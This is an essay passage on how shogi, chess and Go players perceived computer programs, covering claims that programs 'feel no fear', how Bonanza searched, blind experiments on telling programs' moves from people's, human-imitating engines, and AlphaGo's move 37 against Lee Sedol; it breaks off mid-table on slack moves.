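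*清水女流王将 vs あから２０１０* (2011) reports that Akara's four programs had different styles and often selected entirely different moves, although the moves Akara played look fairly consistent in the game record. One program had three votes and the others two each. If their choices still differed after about eight minutes, Akara played the move with the most votes. Someone who only played through the game might have seen a single mind following one plan, but they would have been wrong about how Akara chose its moves.

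Players often described some of the programs' moves as odd. Kimura said that programs found good moves that he and his colleagues had always dismissed by instinct, and that on reflection the moves impressed them. In a discussion printed in Keidanren's *Society 5.0の鍵を握るAIと人の関係* (2017), Habu said that a person could think for a hundred years and not play some of these moves.

Odd moves were probably the exception, though. A developer of the program Gekisashi wrote in *コンピュータ将棋の不遜な挑戦* (2010) that the best programs at the 2009 computer championship played moves that could pass for a professional's. Kaneko Tomoyuki found in *コンピュータ将棋を用いた棋譜の自動解説と評価* that the 2009 champion, GPS Shogi, predicted more than half of the professionals' moves in 27 games. Players probably remember the strange moves better than the many ordinary ones. Researchers later ran experiments on the sense that programs' moves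 are unnatural.

Kimura's own main impression was that programs play evenly and without fuss, which he said stands out when they are losing. A professional resigns in a hopeless position because struggling on is bad manners and ugly, whereas a program plays until checkmate and may throw away pieces to no purpose. Kimura said he had never looked at the game from the program's side, but he guessed that it simply moves as long as it can.

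A human player who is losing but still has chances may choose a slightly worse move that the opponent has probably not considered, because the best move will not help if the opponent also plays the best reply. Some players also think until they have only a minute left for each move. This tempts an opponent with plenty of time to hurry them by answering within about ten seconds, and the opponent's moves may then get worse. Kimura saw none of this in the programs, which seemed to go straight for the best move in every position. In a 2014 interview quoted in Yano Taiga's thesis at Kochi University of Technology, Habu said that human players begin with an overall idea of how they want to play, which gives the contest of wits its meaning, while computer shogi responds to the moment.

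Players who had just finished a game often spoke only about the play. Sato Amahiko borrowed Ponanza before the 2017 match and won almost none of more than 150 practice games. After the match he said that the program was beyond the level of today's players, according to JapanesePod101's *Showdown Between AI and Shogi Master*, a language lesson based on the news. The Japan Times (2010) reported that Shimizu regretted how she had divided her thinking time. Nagase Takuya, who beat the program Selene in 2015, said that he had wanted to skip the middle game, where programs are at their best.

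### Why players say that a program feels no fear

Abe Koru, who won the opening game of the 2013 match, expressed this idea most fully. Kubo quotes him as saying that people are frightened of lines that might turn out badly, so they avoid reading them and look for something safer. The computer, he said, reads those lines properly and plays them. It is not afraid or tired, does not wish to win, and never gives up however badly it is beaten. Abe had come to believe that human players needed all of these qualities.

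Kubo points out that shogi programs have no function that corresponds to emotion or fatigue. Players notice that a program is fearless only by comparing it with themselves. Vending machines are fearless too, but nobody remarks on it because people no longer compare them with humans, as Americans did in the early twentieth century when they called them robots or mechanical men.

Kubo's main example is a 2014 game in which the program Yaneura-o beat Sato Shinya. Sato built an anaguma, a formation with the king in the corner behind a wall of gold and silver generals. Yaneura-o built a lighter formation called a mino. Professionals thought the anaguma side had the advantage in this matchup, which had almost disappeared from their own games, and the result shocked many of them.

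Itodani Tetsuro, then holder of the Ryuo title, suggested to Kubo that programs do well against the anaguma castle because they have no fear. An anaguma takes many moves to build, but it is hard to break down, and its king is hard even to put in check. A player who has built one can stop worrying about defence and concentrate on the attack, and so makes fewer mistakes than a nervous opponent with a weaker castle. Against a program, which does not get nervous, the player loses this advantage but has still used the extra moves to build the castle.

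This is a good explanation of why a formation might work less well against programs than against people, but one game is weak support for it. Yaneura-o's calm opening may also have come more from its programmer than from its search. Akara's developers, for instance, had prepared its opening by hand.

In passages of his book quoted by Ino, Habu writes that a strong player discards about 90 per cent of possible moves by intuition, guided by an aesthetic sense. Programs seem to have no such sense, and he thinks this is because they have no fear. Moves look beautiful when they resemble familiar shapes, and he suspects that human blind spots come from a survival instinct that keeps dangerous choices out of mind. Programs, having no fear, play the moves that these blind spots hide from people.

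Habu's link between beauty and familiarity fits well with Chase and Simon's account of chess masters, who recognise patterns learned from earlier games. His link to survival is speculative, because a player could overlook an unfamiliar move without fearing it.

### How Bonanza found its moves

Bonanza differed from earlier shogi programs in how it searched and how it learned to evaluate positions. Hoki began writing it in 2004, after reading about computer chess. His slides *ゲーム木探索の最適制御* describe a full-width search, which considers every legal move instead of first selecting a few promising ones. Matsubara explains that early chess programs had tried to select moves as humans do, but their knowledge was so poor that they often discarded the right move.

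A shogi position has about 80 legal moves, so looking *n* moves ahead means examining 80ⁿ lines. Alpha-beta pruning can cut this to about 8.9ⁿ at best. Hoki added other shortcuts to Bonanza that in theory reduced it to about a quarter of 2.23ⁿ. At half a million positions a second, Bonanza could then have looked 18 moves ahead in one second. In practice, searching one move deeper multiplied the time by about three in the opening and five in the endgame.

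Bonanza learned its evaluation from 30,000 professional games and 30,000 games from an internet site. Hoki took each position in these games and had a very short search score the move that the player had chosen and all the alternatives. Training then reduced the sum

Σ T(score of an alternative − score of the move played)

over all the alternatives in all the positions. T is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the difference goes from clearly negative to clearly positive, so the sum roughly counts the moves that Bonanza rated above the one actually played. If the player's move scores 40 and four alternatives score 90, 55, 10 and −200, that position adds about 2. Hoki's method adjusted some 10,000 numbers to make the total as small as possible, with a fixed sum for the piece values and a penalty on large numbers, which was heaviest for features that appeared often.

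Bonanza's scoring thus came to reflect what professionals valued, including a safe king. With the king on a common castle square, a gold general next to it added 30 points, and one at the far edge of the board subtracted 150. An enemy gold next to the king mostly counted for 450 points. A pawn, for comparison, was worth 106. The numbers were less reliable for unusual king positions. Hoki listed as a problem one case in which the king was near the middle of the back row and the value of an enemy rook jumped from −400 to +344 between neighbouring squares. The games probably contained too few examples. Yonenaga's odd king move was a sensible attempt to exploit this kind of weakness, although Bonkras broke through his position.

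Hoki also tried Bonanza on a position that other researchers had given to professionals, who had concentrated on three pawn moves. Bonanza examined about 100 million positions and chose one of those three moves, which would have looked natural to a professional. Its search would have looked unnatural, because it spent 43 per cent of it on a rook move and only 18 per cent on the pawn move it played.

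### Is the description correct?

The remark that programs feel no fear describes how they play, but it is also a claim about the process that produces their moves. As a description of their play it is mostly right, because programs entered lines that people avoided and did not play more timidly when they were losing.

It is also partly right about the process. A person may drop a frightening line before calculating it, whereas Bonanza abandoned lines only when their scores or simple rules ruled them out. Its search still skipped moves that left a bishop or rook unpromoted when it could promote, because promotion is nearly always better. Nagase won his 2015 game against Selene after making such a move with a bishop, which caused an error in the program.

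Another difference is how a player allows for their own mistakes. Suppose a quiet move is worth +100, and a sharp move is worth +300 if the player then finds five difficult moves. A slip on any of them loses the game, which scores −1,000. Minimax scores the sharp move at +300 because it assumes the best play by both sides within its search. A person who finds each difficult move nine times in ten will find all five only 59 per cent of the time. The sharp move is then worth about −230 to that person, so the quiet move is better.

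Much of what players call fear may be this kind of allowance, and it is often reasonable. Kimura said that most players who are ahead would rather take a long, clear path to a win than a quicker but harder one. Kubo noted that sensing danger early is part of a professional's strength, so a player who stopped being afraid might get worse.

Programs make mistakes too, because their search depth is limited and their evaluation can be wrong, but minimax does not account for these errors. Akara evaluated its own position as better throughout its game with Shimizu, although professionals thought the game was even or that she was ahead. Matsubara wondered whether this optimistic evaluation had helped Akara. The useless sacrifices that Kimura noticed probably have a similar cause. If a sacrifice delays checkmate beyond the program's search depth, the program scores it above a quiet move that loses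 sooner. The program sacrifices the piece because it has not detected that its position is lost, though an onlooker may see the move as courageous or stubborn.

Bonanza gave danger a good deal of weight, so the remark is wrong if it means that a program ignores danger. Bonanza had learned its weights from people who were afraid of losing. The same feature of a position could frighten a professional and lower Bonanza's score. Unlike the professional, Bonanza still examined the line and accepted the danger if something else outweighed it.

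Fearlessness doesn't explain the programs' strength, although Abe thought it made their strength unsurprising. The programs of Kimura's childhood had no fear either, and he found them laughably weak. In 2005, programs were already better than professionals at checkmate puzzles, but they fell so far behind in the opening and middle game that this skill rarely mattered. Their later improvement came mainly from better search and evaluation.

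The players were often afraid. Kimura said that Watanabe looked extremely tense in 2007. Watanabe was under pressure to build a lead before the endgame, where programs were dangerous, and a loss would have humiliated him. Kimura thought such pressure could make a player hold back when he should attack. A program that never holds back may then seem bolder than it would in a calmer game.

Yano tested a similar idea with a simple poker game. He told 20 players that their opponent was an AI and hard to outwit, while 24 others played against each other. When players with a weak card faced a bet, they called 71.5 per cent of the time against people but only 43 per cent against the program. The best strategy was to call 75 per cent of the time. The program chose at random with fixed probabilities. Yano concluded that the players were intimidated, and suggested that people imagine more about an opponent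 who has no face or gestures. But only one group had read the warning, so the warning alone may have made them cautious. The players were also not shogi professionals. Still, the result shows that what people expect of a program can change how they play against it.

### Learning from the programs

Kubo expected the comparison between people and programs to keep changing. Young professionals were already studying games between programs. He thought that if they copied the programs' persistence, their style would resemble neither the programs' nor the old human one, and players would then describe the programs differently too.

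Kimura described in 2018 how programs had changed when players attack. Players had long believed in building a solid castle first, but within about a year they had learned from programs that the side that attacks first often does better. They now sent their knights forward early, although a knight in shogi can never move back. Habu said in 2017 that seeing more of the programs' moves had widened the range of what players found beautiful.

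Kosaku Noboru's *将棋AIの進化が公式戦の戦型選択に与えた影響* compares official games from 2011 to 2022 with games between programs. Professionals imitated some of the programs' openings but kept playing ranging-rook openings, in which the rook moves sideways early on, although programs rate them poorly. The professional Kamimura Wataru still plays another opening that programs rate poorly, because he makes fewer mistakes in it and a high evaluation does not help him if he cannot find the moves that justify it.

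Keidanren's vice-chair asked Habu whether players understood why the new moves were good, and Habu said that essentially they probably did not. Kimura had recognized the problem early, saying that players who accepted a program's suggestions uncritically became weak as soon as a game left the lines they had studied.

Habu returned to the problem in *AIと未知* (2026). Nearly all professionals now prepare with AI, and even experienced players are prone to mistakes when an opponent plays an unexpected move. Before AI, he wrote, players climbed the mountain one step at a time. Now they can feel as if they have been flown by helicopter to 1,000 metres and told to climb from there with a broken compass. Habu did not think AI had to weaken players' thinking, and he believed some people could use it to learn in six months what once took five years. But he advised players to learn the reasons behind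 a move as well as the move, and sometimes to practise in unfamiliar positions without a program.

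## Experiments on whether players can tell a program's moves from a person's

The professionals who called programs' moves odd or fearless knew that they were facing a program, which may have influenced their judgement. For his doctorate, Nakamichi (2020) ran a fairer test that hid who had made the moves, reported in *Proficiency-focused study of the unnaturalness of shogi programs*. He was studying unnaturalness (*fushizensa*), the impression that a move is not one a person would play. He hoped to build a program that could go easy on weaker players without their noticing, so he needed to know which moves players would recognise as a program's.

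### Twenty games by unnamed players

Six students from a university shogi club and five professionals each read 20 game records on a website. They rated the player who moved first in each game on a scale from 1 (computer) to 5 (human) and wrote down their reasons. Nakamichi told them that the players were of about amateur 1-dan strength, but not how many of them were people. The students all had online ratings above 2,000, against about 1,300 for the players in the records, so every judge was clearly stronger than the players.

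People had played five of the games. The other 15 came from three versions of the program Bonanza that Nakamichi had weakened, with five games of each version playing against itself. One version searched only three moves ahead. Another searched six moves ahead but added large random numbers to its evaluation. The third searched four moves ahead and had learned its evaluation from 30,000 games by 1-dan amateurs.

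| Player | Students' average rating | Professionals' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Program with an evaluation learned from amateurs | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Program with a short search | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Program with random numbers added | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Ten of the 11 judges gave the human games their highest average, five outright and five in a tie, so the moves carried some information about who had played them. But all the judges saw the same five human games, so one or two unusual games could have shifted the averages. Nakamichi drew no statistical conclusions from so little data.

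The professionals gave lower ratings than the students to every group, including the people, so part of the difference between professionals and students is that the professionals were more willing to answer "computer". The professionals were better at telling the program with the short search from the people, rating it 1.2 points lower. The students rated it only 0.4 points lower, and four of the six students gave it the same average as the people. The students separated the program with the random numbers from the people slightly better than the professionals did. The professionals also disagreed among themselves. One gave the human games an average of only 1.8, and another rated the program that had learned from amateurs as more human than the people.

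### Moves that no person would play

In one game by the program with the short search, the opponent's knight threatened a silver general. The program could have captured the knight with its own knight but pushed a pawn elsewhere. Four of the five professionals called this a bad move, and one wrote that no person would play it, whatever their strength. None of the students mentioned the move, and five of the six thought a person had played the game.

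In another game, a human player whose promoted rook was under attack moved it to a square that made no sense to the professionals. One called the move unthinkable and wrote that people do not play it. The students who mentioned the move attributed it to an oversight or a slip of the mouse. The students gave this game an average of 4.7, their highest for any of the 20 games, while the professionals gave it 2.6.

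The professionals correctly judged the move to be bad both times but correctly identified who had played it only once. Both groups cited individual moves more than twice as often as any other reason for suspecting a program, and the professionals did so nearly twice as often as the students. The professionals' most common reason for thinking a player was human was that nothing looked unnatural. Nakamichi warns that the judges may have felt the unnaturalness first and worked out the reasons while writing. That would fit Chase and Simon's view that players cannot easily observe their own pattern recognition.

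Nakamichi concluded that stronger judges more readily find play unnatural because they are more sensitive to bad moves and less tolerant of them. A strong judge sees more of a weak player's mistakes and apparently finds it harder to imagine a person making them. The students, who were closer to the level of the games, either missed the mistakes or found them familiar.

This result doesn't carry over directly to a professional facing a program like Ponanza, because the program is the stronger player and its odd-looking moves are often good.

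### Why distance in skill might hide intention

Nakamichi and Ito (2014) had earlier offered an explanation for both cases in *Entertainment Shogi AI Programs*. They claimed that players cannot feel agency, the sense that someone is acting for a reason, in moves far from their own level. They drew on psychological research in which people explain behaviour by intention, physical laws or design, or give up because it is too complex. Explaining by intention is Dennett's intentional stance. If a move is too deep or too foolish for the player to find a reason for it, this stance fails and the move looks mechanical.

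Nakamichi and Ito used 47 questionnaires from people who had played their program online. Players called it unnatural when the program gave away pieces, missed a checkmate, made a move that achieved nothing or gave pointless checks, and some described such moves as meaningless. One player noticed an odd move but thought a person might have made the same mistake, and still rated the game 4 out of 5 for enjoyment. Players who found the program about as strong as themselves were the most likely to report no unnatural moves.

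The answers fit the theory but support it only weakly, because everyone knew the opponent was a program and the questions were about strength, enjoyment and odd moves, not directly about agency.

### A program that keeps the game level

The program in that study was a version of Bonanza that tries to keep the game even. It searches five moves ahead, scores each candidate move M in the usual way, and then plays the one with the largest

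V₀(M) = −|V(M)|

Here V(M) is the ordinary score. If four moves score +900, +350, +40 and −120, ordinary Bonanza plays the first and the levelling version plays the third. When its opponent makes a mistake, the levelling version tends to make one of about the same size. In test games against a version that searched one move ahead, ordinary Bonanza at this depth lost almost no games, but the levelling version lost nearly half.

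In *Proposal and Evaluation of System of Dynamic Adapting Method to Player's Skill* (2016), Nakamichi and Ito tested whether players notice these deliberate bad moves. Five beginners and five experienced players each played two games against the levelling program, two against ordinary Bonanza with a five-move search and two against Bonanza with a one-move search. The players thought aloud during the games and labelled each of the program's moves good, ordinary or bad. The researchers did not tell them how strong the programs were or that one adjusted its play. Afterwards, a nine-move search identified which moves were actually bad.

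According to Nakamichi's thesis, the experienced players noticed 31.0 per cent of the bad moves by the one-move program and 22.5 per cent of those by the levelling program. They won 90 per cent of their games against each, so a difference in results does not explain the gap. Beginners noticed at most 4.6 per cent of any program's bad moves. These percentages are low partly because Nakamichi counted a move as bad if it lowered the evaluation and differed from the analysing program's choice, so many of these moves may have been trivial errors.

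Players could miss serious mistakes too. One beginner dropped a pawn without seeing that the program could now take a silver general for nothing. The levelling program gave check with its promoted bishop instead, losing 1,608 points on a scale where a pawn is worth about 100. The beginner talked through where the king could go and which pieces could block the check, but never mentioned the silver. The beginner then moved the king, leaving the silver where it was, and the game was level again.

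The beginner could hardly notice that the program had not taken the silver without first seeing that the silver was in danger. A mistake can therefore look natural to an opponent who overlooks the same thing. The program's rule led it to pass up whatever the player had just given away, and it had no model of what this player could see.

The experienced players also condemned good moves, more than twice as often against the two programs with a five-move search as against the one-move program. This supports the idea that a move can look wrong because it is too good for the player judging it to understand, as well as because it is below that player's standard.

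The researchers also put the levelling program on an international shogi site, where 1,009 people played 6,447 games of more than 50 moves against it and won 47 per cent. When 39 players rated its strength on a scale where 3 meant as strong as themselves, the average was 3.0. One complained of being toyed with in the palm of its hand, and a player quoted in the 2014 paper thought it was trying to prolong the game. Both comments describe the program's rule fairly well, but the researchers had told the online players that the program adjusted to their strength, so those players did not have to work this out from the moves alone.

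### Measuring the difference without judges

Fujita and Takeuchi (2024), in *Differences of Feature or Mean value loss between AI and Humans*, directly compared the moves of shogi players and programs with ratings between 2,200 and 2,400. They counted how often certain kinds of move occurred and calculated the average loss, which is how far the evaluation falls with each move, averaged over all the moves. For example, a player whose four moves lose 0, 20, 100 and 40 points has an average loss of 40.

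In the opening, 12.4 per cent of the programs' moves were captures, compared with 8.9 per cent of people's. Over the whole game, the programs also moved their kings more often, in 6.2 per cent of moves compared with 4.8 per cent for people. Both retreated pieces about equally often, but people's retreats were worse, losing 79 points on average compared with 71 for their moves overall. The programs lost about 59 points on average, both on retreats and on moves overall. The authors suggest that people find retreats hard to judge because shogi is mostly about moving forward.

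These differences are probably too small for a judge to see in one game. In 20 opening moves, a program would make two or three captures and a person about two. The difference only becomes clear over many games, and statistical cheat detection also works better with more moves. The programs and the people may also have differed in strength, since the authors used a single program to match ratings from two sites. Some of the programs' lower average loss may therefore reflect better play.

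The same doubt applies to a measure for chess. In *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025) measured how entangled the pieces are by drawing a network with a link wherever a piece attacks an enemy piece, protects a friendly piece under attack, or guards an empty square that an enemy piece could enter. They defined strategic tension as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records these links. It measures how quickly the number of possible paths through the network grows as the paths get longer, and it tends to be higher when the network has more links.

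Suppose a white knight and a white rook both attack a black pawn, and a black bishop defends it. If we ignore the rest of the board, the pawn has three links and each of the other pieces has one. The tension is then √3, or about 1.73. If the knight takes the pawn and the bishop takes the knight, only the rook's attack on the bishop is left, and the tension falls to 1. A player who delays the exchange keeps the tension higher.

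One study compared 1,200 games by grandmasters with 1,200 between the leading programs Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero. Tension peaked higher in the human games but then fell faster, as people exchanged pieces and simplified the position. The programs maintained the tension for longer.

This result fits the shogi professionals' remark that programs leave dangers unresolved, but Cerioli and colleagues accept that their measure does not clearly separate artificial play from play that is merely stronger. Total tension also rises with a human player's rating and thinking time, and with the depth of Stockfish's search. Random moves produced even more tension than the programs did, so a tense position is not by itself a sign of skill.

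### Programs that imitate people

Alan Turing proposed a blind test in chess in 1948. The judge would play against a hidden opponent and try to tell whether it was a person or a machine. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) notes that Turing wanted the person to be "a rather poor" player, perhaps because no machine of the time could have passed for a good one. His condition anticipates Nakamichi's point that the players' strength affects the result.

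Some recent programs are designed to play like people instead of as well as possible. Maia, from 2020, is a set of nine networks, each trained to predict the moves of online players in one rating band between 1100 and 1900. It plays from its policy network without search. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia does not explicitly model how people think. But it chooses the same move as a person more than half the time, and *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) found that it favors captures and checks, as people do. Maia and its successor imitate the typical player at a given rating. According to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), imitating individual champions is still unsolved.

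In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a program called Allie on 91 million fast online games. It predicts which move a person would play, how long they would think and when they would resign. Its first choice matched the human move 55.7 per cent of the time, against 51.6 per cent for Maia. One version of Allie plays straight from its policy network. Another adds Monte Carlo tree search, and searches more in positions where it predicts that a person would think longer.

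In an online trial, 2,412 people played 7,483 games against Maia and several versions of Allie. One player who faced the version without search wrote, "I really felt like I was playing against a human". A player who faced the version with variable search also praised it for playing like a human and making human mistakes. Other players complained that Allie blundered late in the game and took a long time over obvious moves.

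The complaint about late blunders is puzzling, because Allie predicts human moves more accurately towards the end of a game. Everyone in the trial knew that the opponent was a program. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much this affected the players' opinions, and they recommend a blind test.

In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether chess players could tell the moves of another program, LLAMIA, from a person's. LLAMIA combines a language model with the network of Leela Chess Zero and feeds the network's internal activity directly into the language model. For comparison, the researchers built LLAMIA-Verb, whose language model receives the network's advice only as text. Twelve players, all rated 1700 or higher, detected LLAMIA-Verb in 72 per cent of trials and LLAMIA in 39 per cent,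 compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Judges who cannot tell programs from people, but who answer "human" 61 per cent of the time, would also produce the 39 per cent figure, so it does not show that LLAMIA seemed more human than a person. Interpreting it requires knowing how often the judges mistake people for programs. Such mistakes can be common. In a 2012 shooting-game contest described by Nakamichi, judges recognised real players as human only 41.4 per cent of the time on average, while the two best programs passed as human about 52 per cent of the time.

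Harini and colleagues also write that LLAMIA learned to look human without training on human moves. But its training tasks included predicting the moves that people had played, with a reward for correct predictions, so its resemblance to people is less surprising than they suggest. The study had only 12 judges, none rated below 1700, so it provides little evidence about how a judge's rating affects detection. Nakamichi's experiment provides better evidence, although it dealt with shogi and had even fewer judges.

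There is less evidence on Go. Nakamichi mentions a 2011 contest in which programs were meant to pass as people on a small 9-by-9 board, but he gives no results. Harini and colleagues built a Go version of LLAMIA and tested how well it predicted human moves, but they did not use judges.

### What a correct detection says about the process

Players can detect some programs, at least when the program is weak in an unusual way or does not vary its play as people do. They are much less reliable when a program has learned to play the moves people play. Even when they are right, they may learn very little about how the program works.

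LLAMIA and LLAMIA-Verb used the same language model and chess network, but players usually detected only LLAMIA-Verb, probably because its moves looked too much like a strong program's. LLAMIA-Verb followed the network's top recommendation in 62 to 76 per cent of cases, whatever the task. When LLAMIA was imitating people, it most often consulted the network and then played a different move.

Nakamichi's three weakened programs also used the same basic search method, yet the students' average ratings for them ranged from 2.4 to 3.4. Allie gave players the impression of a human opponent whether or not it searched. In all these cases the judges responded to the moves, and similar methods could produce moves that looked human or artificial.

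A judge can learn more about a program if its method produces a recognisable pattern of play. Nakamichi expected a program with a professional's evaluation and a very short search to play as if it had expert intuition but could not see a loss a few moves away. Some of his judges named uneven strength at different stages of a game as a sign of a program. Someone who noticed such a pattern and suspected a short search would have some evidence for that claim about the program's process, and could test it by letting the program search further. A judge who says that no person would play a certain move has not identified a cause to test, and in the case of the promoted rook, a person had played the move.

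## Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, 2016

In March 2016 Lee Sedol played five games against AlphaGo in Seoul. Everyone watching knew which side was the program, unlike the judges in Nakamichi's shogi experiment. AlphaGo's developers could follow its estimates during the games and later made some of them public, so several of the players' impressions can be checked against what the program computed.

Lee had won 18 world titles and expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. He lost the first three games, won the fourth and lost the fifth. Each side had two hours and then three periods of 60 seconds, according to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a running account of the match by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive.

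### Fan Hui's first impressions

Before it played Lee Sedol, AlphaGo had beaten another professional, the European champion Fan Hui, in all five games of a match at DeepMind's London offices in October 2015. In a statement afterwards, printed in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, Fan said that people get tired or want to win too much, whereas the program was so strong and stable that it seemed "like a wall". He added that if nobody had told him it was a program, he might have taken it for a real person who was a little strange but very strong.

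Toby Manning, who refereed AlphaGo's match against Fan, played through the games and could not tell from the moves which side was the computer. He noticed that AlphaGo used less time than Fan and tended to play calmly instead of starting fights.

If Fan was right about himself, he could not have identified AlphaGo as a machine from its moves alone, and some of the feeling of facing a wall came from knowing what he was playing. He was guessing, though, since he had known all along. DeepMind then hired him as an adviser, and he watched Lee's match from the playing room. His later comments are well informed, but they come from someone who was working with the developers.

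### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game, on 10 March, and its opening looked odd. On move 13 it played at the top of the board, though professionals would have extended at the bottom first, and on move 15 it made a forcing move that players usually save for much later. One commentator thought these moves might be mistakes that slightly favoured Lee, according to a report that day by SHINE, a Shanghai news site.

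Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone on the side away from the edge. It presses the opponent down towards the edge. Players normally use it from the fourth line against a stone on the third. The opponent can then push along the third line and secure two points of territory under each new stone, while the attacker builds a wall facing the centre. AlphaGo played its shoulder hit on the fifth line, against a white stone on the fourth. Lee could now secure three points with each stone, which players had long considered too much territory to give up for a wall.

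The English-language commentator Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional, at first took the move for a transmission error, according to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay by a computer scientist who watched the game live. In the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo*, transcribed in Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, one commentator thought the move was a mistake. Another called it original and exciting but didn't know whether it was good or bad.

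Fan was shocked too. He says in the film that people would never play there because the move is simply bad, although they could not say why. Then he changed his mind, though it is unclear how quickly. The longer he looked, the more he saw the new stone connecting all the black stones into a kind of network. Anders Kierulf, who writes Go software, gave a similar explanation on the day of the game. He pointed out in *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) that the shoulder hit made the strange forcing move on move 15 work, and that AlphaGo even ended up with ten points of territory in that area.

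Lee was outside smoking when Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who placed AlphaGo's stones, put the move on the board. He came back and thought for more than 12 minutes instead of his usual one or two. In the film he says he had believed AlphaGo worked by calculating probabilities, but that this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

Lee's reported remarks at the press conference that day were only about strength. He said he was speechless, had never felt ahead and thought AlphaGo had played a "near-perfect game", according to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016). His remark about creativity comes from a film released the following year, so he may have formed that view after the game, when he knew the result and had heard what others thought of the move.

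### How AlphaGo found the move

Almost all professional commentators agreed that no person would have chosen move 37. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, checked the program and found that it had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a person playing there. About 325 points were still empty, so a stone placed at random would have been about 30 times as likely to land there.

The 1 in 10,000 figure came from the policy network. Sarah Dean of Cornell University explains in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) that DeepMind first trained this network to predict about 30 million moves by strong players on an internet server. The figure therefore estimates how often strong online players, most of them amateurs, would choose the move, and it may be inaccurate for a move so rare. On its own, this network won 11 per cent of games against Pachi, an older Go program. DeepMind improved a copy of it through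 more than a million games of self-play, and the copy won 85 per cent.

DeepMind trained the value network on another 30 million games that the improved copy played against itself. The network learned to predict the winner from one position in each game. During a real game, the search took its move suggestions from the original network, which imitated people, rather than from the improved copy. A simpler, faster policy that was not a neural network also played some positions out to the end, which gave a second estimate of the chance of winning alongside the value network's. This account describes the version that DeepMind published in January 2016, and the team kept training the program until shortly before the match.

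AlphaGo examined about 60,000 positions a second, more than 3,000 times fewer than Deep Blue, so it could not give every move equal attention. An example shows how it could still arrive at a move that its own policy network had almost ruled out. Take the selection rule given earlier for AlphaGo Zero, set c to 1, and count a move as even (0.50) until its first visit. Suppose that a conventional move has nearly all the probability and a value of 0.52. The unusual move has a probability of 0.0001. The search first tries the unusual move when

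0.50 + 0.0001 × √N > 0.52 + 1/√N

where N is the number of visits so far. This happens after about 58,000 visits. If the value network then scores the unusual move at 0.55, the search keeps returning to it, and after about 117,000 visits it has overtaken the conventional one. At 60,000 positions a second, that takes about two seconds. If the score comes out at 0.51, the search drops the move again.

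The values in this example are invented. Silver mentions the probability of move 37 but not how the search scored it against the alternatives. The example shows that the value network's estimate could outweigh the policy network's low probability, which is a reasonable way to understand Silver's remark that AlphaGo had gone beyond its human guide.

Later programs have given the move a much higher probability. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), the program KataGo reviews the game and would have made one exchange elsewhere before playing the same move. A recent version of KataGo's network, which learned from self-play, gives move 37 a probability of about 25 per cent before any search. The long odds of 2016 therefore reflected the human play AlphaGo had learned from, and do not show that the move was hard for a program to find.

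### Was the move creative?

Lee contrasted creativity with calculating probabilities, which is how AlphaGo found move 37. He might still have been right to call it creative, depending on what he meant by the word.

In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, Hassabis defends calling move 37 creative. He writes that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, so a move is truly creative only if it is also effective. Move 37 meets both conditions, since commentators had never seen anything like it in such a position and KataGo rates it as a good move. The definition excludes Deep Blue's odd rook move of 1997, which was surprising but probably came from a bug.

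Hassabis exaggerates when he calls move 37 the critical move of the game. According to analysis by today's stronger programs, the balance hardly changes around that point, Lee's reply was fine, and Black had other moves that were about as good. This doesn't count against calling the move creative, because Hassabis's definition of creativity only requires it to be effective.

Used in this way, "creative" means only that the move was good and that people would hardly ever play it. To call the program creative is also to predict that AlphaGo will keep finding good moves outside human convention. The match supported that prediction. In the fifth game, for example, AlphaGo's 40th move loosely connected its groups on both sides of the board. Fan, who wrote DeepMind's commentary on the game, said the move had "surpassed our imagination" but that everyone agreed it was right once they saw it (Fan,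 Gu and Zhou, in *Challenge Match*).

The word "creative" is harder to defend as a description of how AlphaGo chose the move. A creative person often wants to do something new, and Lee says in the film that as a young player he looked for moves nobody else had thought of. AlphaGo's search gave no credit for novelty. Silver said that AlphaGo "knew" move 37 was unlikely, but this knowledge was a low probability that made the search examine the move later and made the program less likely to choose it.

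Fan called move 37 a moment of inspiration and explained it by saying that AlphaGo's decisions were free of human tradition and teaching. That explanation fits AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, but not the program Lee faced, which used a network trained to imitate people to suggest moves for its search.

One of DeepMind's engineers says in the film that AlphaGo is "a very, very simple program", and Dean basically agrees. She means that DeepMind built it from standard parts, on a very large scale and with careful engineering. That is a weak objection to calling AlphaGo creative, since simple parts can produce results their designers did not foresee. Describing a player's nerve cells would not show that the player lacked creativity either.

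Lee still called AlphaGo creative in *8 years later* (Lee, 2024), an essay for Google's blog. He argued that Go has so many possible positions that AlphaGo "has to be creative, not just calculative". The number of positions does show that a program cannot play well by checking them all. AlphaGo could play well without doing so because its networks had learned which moves to examine and how to judge the results. Someone could reasonably call this intuition, or even creativity, but Lee's argument does not show that it was more than calculation.

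At a reunion with Lee in April 2026, Hassabis called move 37 the "most incredible moment" of the match and said it had demonstrated that AI can show creativity, according to The Korea Times (2026).

### Slack moves

Players also puzzled over AlphaGo's slack moves, which gave away a point or two when it was ahead. One speaker in the documentary says they look lazy. A person who played this way might have been careless or wanted to spare the opponent a heavy defeat.

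Thore Graepel, a DeepMind researcher, reminded viewers during the second game that AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and not its margin. Suppose that Black is ahead and can choose between a quiet move and an ambitious one:

| Move | Chance of winning | Margin if Black wins | Margin if Black loses | Average result for Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 98% | 1.5 points | 0.5 points | +1.5 points |
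| Ambitious | 90% | 11.5 points | 8.5 points | +9.5 points |

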